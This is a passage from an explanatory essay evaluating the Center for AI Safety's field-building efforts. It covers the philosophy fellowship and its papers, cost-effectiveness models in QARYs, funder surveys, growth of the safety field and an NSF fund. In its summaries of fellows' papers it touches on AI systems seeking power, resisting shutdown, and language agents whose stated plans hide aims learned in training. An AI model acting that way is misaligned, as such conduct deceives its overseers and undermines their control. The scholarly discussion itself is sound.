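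Some of the grantees already had ties to CAIS. Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that two of the projects were at the University of Illinois. Li and Zico Kolter, another grantee, were both listed collaborators on the cluster and SafeBench judges, and Kolter had also co-written the paper on getting around safeguards. But the grantees also included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent skeptic of claims about existential risk. CAIS had designed its programs to reach academics like him, and here another organization recruited one with a grant.

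### Seven months for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued for hiring philosophers because AI safety was a young field with vague ideas. People argued over whether an AI would "seek power" or "accept being switched off" but hadn't agreed on what those phrases meant. CAIS pointed out in *About Us* that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had already helped to develop the field. It wanted its fellows to find and analyze unclear concepts, then publish the results to guide technical researchers and decision-makers.

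*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered a $60,000 grant for January to August 2023, plus student fees and a housing stipend. The fellowship was aimed mainly at doctoral students and postdocs, though at least one fellow, Cameron Kirk-Giannini, was already an assistant professor. Fellows had to work full time on the program's subjects and could do unrelated research only in their free time. Guest speakers included the Yale ethicist Shelly Kagan, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and two safety researchers from Google DeepMind.

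CAIS announced the fellowship two months before FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy's $1,433,000 grant, which covered more than the fellowship, is dated February 2023, a month after the fellowship was due to start. Twelve fellows at $60,000 each come to $720,000, about half the grant. Housing, fees and staff would have added to that, but there is no public breakdown, so the fellowship's total cost is unknown.

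By the end of 2023 the Center for AI Safety credited its dozen fellows with 21 research papers, two books and three workshops at leading philosophy conferences. They had also started a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, which had received over 30 submissions. Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Hendrycks, so it was partly an in-house project. But the fellows are unlikely to have written most of the submissions on top of their other work, so the issue is some of the better evidence that the fellowship got other philosophers to write about AI safety.

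### What the fellows published

The 21 papers included unpublished drafts. The fellows posted their midpoint drafts on LessWrong for feedback, so their first readers already cared about the subject. By October 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* recorded four papers as published in journals. Two were in *AI & Society*, one in *Inquiry* and one in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, among the most respected journals in its field. Some of this work had probably begun before the fellowship, since philosophy journals are slow and Elliott Thornley posted his first draft on February 20, within weeks of the start.

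In one of the *AI & Society* papers, Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Language agents are systems that repeatedly call on a language model to make and carry out plans. Their goals and plans are written in ordinary language, so people can state a goal directly and read the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents are therefore much easier to align than systems that learn their goals through trial and error. Their argument depends on whether the written plan actually drives the agent's behavior. If the underlying model has learned other aims in training, reading the plan will give people false reassurance about what the agent will do.

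In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro argued that being moral and being safe are separate properties. He was criticizing a popular safety strategy, which is to give an AI good moral rules and trust that it will then be safe. He argued that a system could follow a standard version of deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by rules and duties, and still be dangerous, even though deontology seems suited to the strategy because it forbids many kinds of harm. Where morality and safety conflict, he thought designers should choose safety. The paper began as a fellowship draft and appeared in *Philosophical Studies*.

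J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and resources because they would help it achieve that goal. Much of the case for existential risk from AI depends on this claim. Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendency to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the argument from instrumental convergence gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

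Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discussed this result in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They accepted that some of the traditional arguments may fail, at least if we know nothing about an AI's goals, but thought the question was still under investigation. They were also sympathetic to the idea that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to wipe people out, just as states seek power without destroying every rival. The dispute is partly over what to assume about an AI's goals, because developers do not pick them at random, and training might make power-seeking more or less likely than Gallow's model implies. CAIS had asked for this sort of clarification, although Goldstein was himself a fellow, so the exchange was partly among colleagues.

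Some of the fellows' work challenged CAIS's approach. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, defends a very broad definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. It objects to defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Hendrycks's courses and textbook rely heavily on both approaches. The paper argues that researchers should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without "arbitrary distinctions."

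### Who kept working on AI

At least five of the dozen continued to work on AI. D'Alessandro moved to a research post at Oxford, and MINT's *William D’Alessandro* describes him as interested in AI's effects across many domains. In 2025, he and Kirk-Giannini published a survey of the parts of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most. Jacqueline Harding wrote the paper on definitions with Kirk-Giannini, and Goldstein co-wrote the discussion of Gallow. Thornley was helping to train others by 2025, when he led a project in a program run by FIG, which gives postgraduates part-time work on philosophy for safe AI.

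At least five out of twelve is a good result for a seven-month program if the fellowship caused it. But some of the five were already heading that way. According to Rutgers University, Kirk-Giannini had turned part of his research toward AI and other new technologies after becoming interested in them in graduate school. CAIS could learn more about the fellowship's effect by comparing the fellows with the strongest applicants it rejected, but it has not published such a comparison.

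CAIS never ran a second philosophy fellowship, although Zhang had said it would be excited to do so if the first went well. It turned to other disciplines on a smaller scale. In 2023 it held a three-day workshop for 20 legal academics and policy specialists, and some of the lawyers later founded a consortium of legal academics interested in AI safety. It held another workshop in 2024, on governing AI chips, which 14 professors of hardware security attended.

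In 2026 CAIS again paid academics for their time. Its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) offered scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields $25,000 for the period from June 1 to August 21. The monthly pay is about the same as in 2023, but professors can spare a summer much more easily than seven months. In the announcement, CAIS promised "institutional space to pivot research agendas toward AI" and asked fellows for initial results that they could later develop into an article or a lecture series.

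## Attempts to measure whether the programs grew the field

In 2023 CAIS commissioned cost-effectiveness models to try to work out which programs produced the most safety research for the money. It published the models and their code on July 10. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers ML Safety Scholars and three other ways of supporting students. A second analysis, published the same day, covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, the workshop and the social at NeurIPS in 2022. Neither includes the computing cluster or the philosophy fellowship.

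### Quality-adjusted research years

The modelers expressed benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. QARYs exclude any benefit from influencing politicians or military leaders. Estimating how far each program reduced the risk of catastrophe would have required much stronger assumptions.

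For one participant, the formula is:

QARYs = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt

- E is the value of this type of researcher compared with a research scientist.
- A is the person's ability compared with the average machine learning researcher.
- L is the share of a full working year spent on research.
- R is the topic's relevance, where adversarial robustness is 1.
- P is productivity compared with the person's peak.
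- D is the discount for work done later.
- S is the chance that the person still works in AI.

The integral adds up the last five factors over the 60 years after the program starts. The modelers calculated the total with and without the program, and the difference is the program's counterfactual effect. They divided that by the cost in millions of dollars to get the cost-effectiveness.

In the simplest example, a $100,000 program reaches 100 average researchers who would otherwise have spent their careers on topics with no relevance to safety. Afterwards, their work has an average relevance of 0.01. Every other factor is 1, so each person adds 0.01 × 60 years = 0.6 QARYs and the group adds 60. Because the program cost $0.1 million, that is 600 QARYs per $1 million. The result would be the same if one person switched entirely to adversarial robustness for 60 years and the other 99 carried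 on as before.

### Why a party beat a summer school

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
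| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| *For comparison:* funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| *For comparison:* funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

By these estimates, the social was about 1,500 times as cost-effective as ML Safety Scholars. Much of the gap comes from the cost per person. The social cost about $15 for each person it reached, the workshop $200 and the competition $300, while the Scholars budget came to about $5,200 per graduate. However, a social can't grow much, and the modelers did not conclude that CAIS should replace its other programs with socials.

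The estimates also depended on how participants were weighted by seniority. The modelers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. These weights roughly doubled the estimates for the social and the workshop, which attracted many professors. They cut the estimate for the competition by more than 60 percent, because far more of its entrants were engineers. Professors deserve extra weight because they choose what their research groups work on, but the factor of ten is a guess.

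The modelers also guessed at how much the programs changed what people studied, and they assumed very small effects. For the competition, they gave trojan research a relevance of 10, compared with 1 for adversarial robustness. They assumed that entrants already spent half their research time on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then supposed that the competition shifted 2 percent of entrants' later research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. That increase is tiny for one person, but it adds up over hundreds of people and whole careers.

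ML Safety Scholars scored badly mainly because the modelers thought it made relatively little difference to what its students would later work on. This fits the exit survey, in which few graduates were complete newcomers. The modelers expected Intro to ML Safety to be more cost-effective but gave no estimate for it.

The modelers also considered a workshop with $75,000 less in prize money. They estimated that it would keep about 70 percent of the benefit for a third of the cost, which suggests that CAIS overpaid if each entrant would change direction just as much for a smaller prize. But they thought the prizes for x-risk analyses were one reason entrants might change direction at all.

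### Research now or research later

The modelers treated research as 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work done today, and the estimate in the simple example drops from 600 QARYs per $1 million to about 45. They argued that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have more influence over their direction. They thought even a rate of 30 percent was plausible, especially if advanced AI was coming soon.

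The discount lowered the estimates most for students, because they have years of study ahead of them. Together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, it cut the estimates for the conference programs about 14-fold and the estimate for ML Safety Scholars about 50-fold.

Someone could reasonably hold the opposite view, that the best safety work can't be done until models are more advanced and concepts are better. If research became 20 percent more valuable each year, a research year today would be worth 0.23 of a research year eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate entering the third year would finish a PhD. Under CAIS's discount, a research year today is worth six at that later date. The two views therefore differ about 26-fold on the value of that student's first year as a qualified researcher.

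If later research is valued highly enough, undergraduate stipends become the best of all the programs. ML Safety Scholars improves too, but its low rank isn't due only to CAIS's discount on later research. Before that discount and the smaller adjustments, it scored 1,000 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 5,500 for the competition, 18,000 for the stipends and 47,000 for the workshop.

### Where the numbers came from

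*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* states that most of its assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought," and that the modelers then adjusted them for consistency. It presents the results as a starting point for discussion, and CAIS did not fully endorse every number.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong still wanted to know where the most important guesses came from. One reader calculated that the social supposedly raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257. This implied a gain of about half a QARY per attendee, which the reader found surprising for a single evening. The reader also noticed that the code divided a total by 400 attendees, although the model produced about 312 on average. If that was a mistake, correcting it would change the answer by less than a third, while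 a different guess about relevance could change it far more.

Another reader asked how the modelers had estimated the number of people who changed direction. One replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programs what participants worked on before and after, then applied CAIS's judgments about which topics mattered. The modeler agreed that surveying participants would be better, but argued that the ranking of the conference programs did not depend much on these guesses. The assumed effects on research differed only about twofold between programs, while the cost per person differed about 20-fold and the average seniority about sevenfold.

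The reader was not satisfied, and the objection was reasonable. The assumed effects differ only twofold because the people consulted guessed similar numbers for each program. If workshops changed 100 times as many minds as socials, the ranking would reverse. The competition scored only a little over twice as well as funding a scientist directly, so the two could be about equal if the competition shifted 1 percent of later research instead of 2. The social would still score better than direct funding if its estimate were 100 times too high, but it would be worth nothing if the people who came were already going to do the same research.

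Readers also questioned the figures for direct funding. One asked how a single year of a scientist's work could produce 84 QARYs. A modeler explained that the scientist was assumed to be ten times as able as average and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before small deductions for time and productivity. A reader who then searched the code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the ten came from, but nobody in the thread replied. The published 84 makes sense only with the tenfold ability, so the setting was probably somewhere the reader had not looked. If ability had been set to one, funding a scientist would have scored about 17 instead of 170, and CAIS's programs would have looked even better by comparison.

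Someone assessing AI Safety Camp, a separate training program, later used the same unit and estimated 333 QARYs per $1 million, then cut the estimate to about 75 after learning about the 20 percent discount and the low weight for engineers. The unit helps show which assumptions people disagree about, but its results mean little without the list of assumptions behind them. A third reader asked whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the models, and apparently got no answer.

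### What funders and safety researchers said

Funders were in a good position to judge the programs from outside, but they published very little. Open Philanthropy made four grants to CAIS, totaling about $12.5 million. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* explains $4 million of that with a one-sentence description of CAIS's work and a note that it fits the funder's interest in risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support, so that decision reveals little about what it thought of the results. The grant notices contain no evaluation of any CAIS program, and independent evaluations of the workshops, competitions, cluster or fellowship are hard to find.

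Open Philanthropy had given fuller reasons for an earlier grant to an academic safety center. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for a center led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped the center would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. CAIS had much the same aim six years later, when the earlier grant may already have been having an effect. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) also described safety workshops and panels as "a regular fixture" of NeurIPS and other large AI conferences, the year before CAIS held its first.

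Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 it asked 329 of them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent named effective altruism conferences. CAIS is not among the 27 influences in the published table, whose lowest entries had five mentions. SERI MATS, a research training program, and the Atlas Fellowship, which like CAIS were new, got six mentions each.

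This is weak evidence against CAIS. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, and CAIS opened its first programs only in mid-2022. The results therefore largely exclude the surge of interest after ChatGPT, but they also exclude most of what CAIS did. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organizations that recruit people into the field, so it could easily have missed a professor who became interested at a NeurIPS workshop. Respondents may also have thought of programs Open Philanthropy paid for because it was the one asking.

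The funder later collected individual career stories, and several people credited a particular conversation or an in-person retreat. This gives some support to the idea behind the socials. But most of these people were already reading about AI risk or belonged to a student group, so their stories are weak evidence about whether an evening event can interest a skeptical researcher.

Academics who study the AI safety community have asked what keeps it together rather than which programs work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly) and existential risk had merged into a single community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. They examined four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting,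 safety research, and prize competitions.

CAIS used prizes to attract people from outside this community, while Ahmed and colleagues treat prizes as one way the community develops and spreads its own ideas. Both can be true, since a contest can bring in newcomers and teach them what the organizers consider important. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes Ahmed and colleagues' study as a warning about a monoculture, in which close networks and shared jargon make it harder for outsiders to challenge claims. If that's right, the field could grow and still be narrow. But the study covers the whole community and doesn't isolate the effect of any one organization. It also names another cause of growth besides ChatGPT, the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022.

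### A field that nearly tripled

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of these, 489 worked at 45 organizations on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, which leaves roughly 600 in technical research. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, though some of them had probably been doing similar work under another label.

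The field clearly grew, but CAIS's contribution is much harder to identify. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just before CAIS's workshop at NeurIPS. Non-technical work seems to have grown faster from around 2023, although a straight line also fits the figures from 2010 to 2025 well. Either ChatGPT or CAIS could have caused a faster rise in 2023. The courses can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if all 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars had taken full-time safety jobs by 2025, they would make up 9 percent of it, and many were probably still studying.

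CAIS also helped create the surge that makes its programs hard to judge. In 2023 it published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which it credits with making the subject acceptable in public debate. The statement made the front page of the *New York Times*, and the British prime minister responded to it. Some of the people who entered the field that year may have done so because of CAIS without joining one of its programs.

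The 2025 count is a poor match for CAIS's goal in any case. It counts staff at organizations, so it probably misses many professors and students who work on safety part of the time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. If most of the new jobs are in that ecosystem, the field could have nearly tripled without universities changing much. The count is also far from what Oliver Z described in 2022, a significant proportion of machine learning researchers working directly on safety, given that NeurIPS alone attracts more than ten thousand people a year.

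### The National Science Foundation fund

CAIS has a more direct link to university research through a $20 million fund at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much of the country's academic science. CAIS says it "helped initiate and advise" the fund. The fund is larger than Open Philanthropy's total grants to CAIS, so even a modest part in creating it could matter more than many of CAIS's own programs.

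NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, names Open Philanthropy and its sister foundation Good Ventures as partners. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF published the call on February 27, 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. Federal agencies normally need longer than that to agree on a program with private partners, so planning probably began before ChatGPT's release. The fund is therefore one of the few signs of growth that the surge in interest after ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused, although the surge may have increased the number of applicants.

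The call also has much in common with Hendrycks's approach. NSF requested systems that withstand extreme events and ways to monitor them for unexpected behavior. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary tasks, which is very close to the condition Hendrycks had set for safety research. These similarities make CAIS's claim more believable, but they don't prove that CAIS shaped the text, since other researchers held similar views. However, NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which was a large part of CAIS's program and the subject of its main competitions.

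In June 2024 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million (Cooper, 2024). Most of the projects NSF described concern robots, vehicles, power grids or the mathematics of control. A Princeton team planned to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and step in when necessary, and a Virginia team wanted to find rare situations in which driving software fails. The University of Wisconsin–Madison project, on detecting unusual data, is close to what CAIS calls monitoring. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical guarantees for generative AI such as ChatGPT, in both the near and long term.

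Engineers had worked on the safety of vehicles and control systems long before CAIS existed, so some of this money probably went to people already doing similar research. The fund may still have drawn them toward machine learning, and NSF wanted to create a community of researchers. In February 2025 the University of Pennsylvania hosted an NSF workshop on safe AI, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists participants from more than 20 universities. CAIS hoped to reach established academics like these, but the list doesn't show how many had changed what they worked on.
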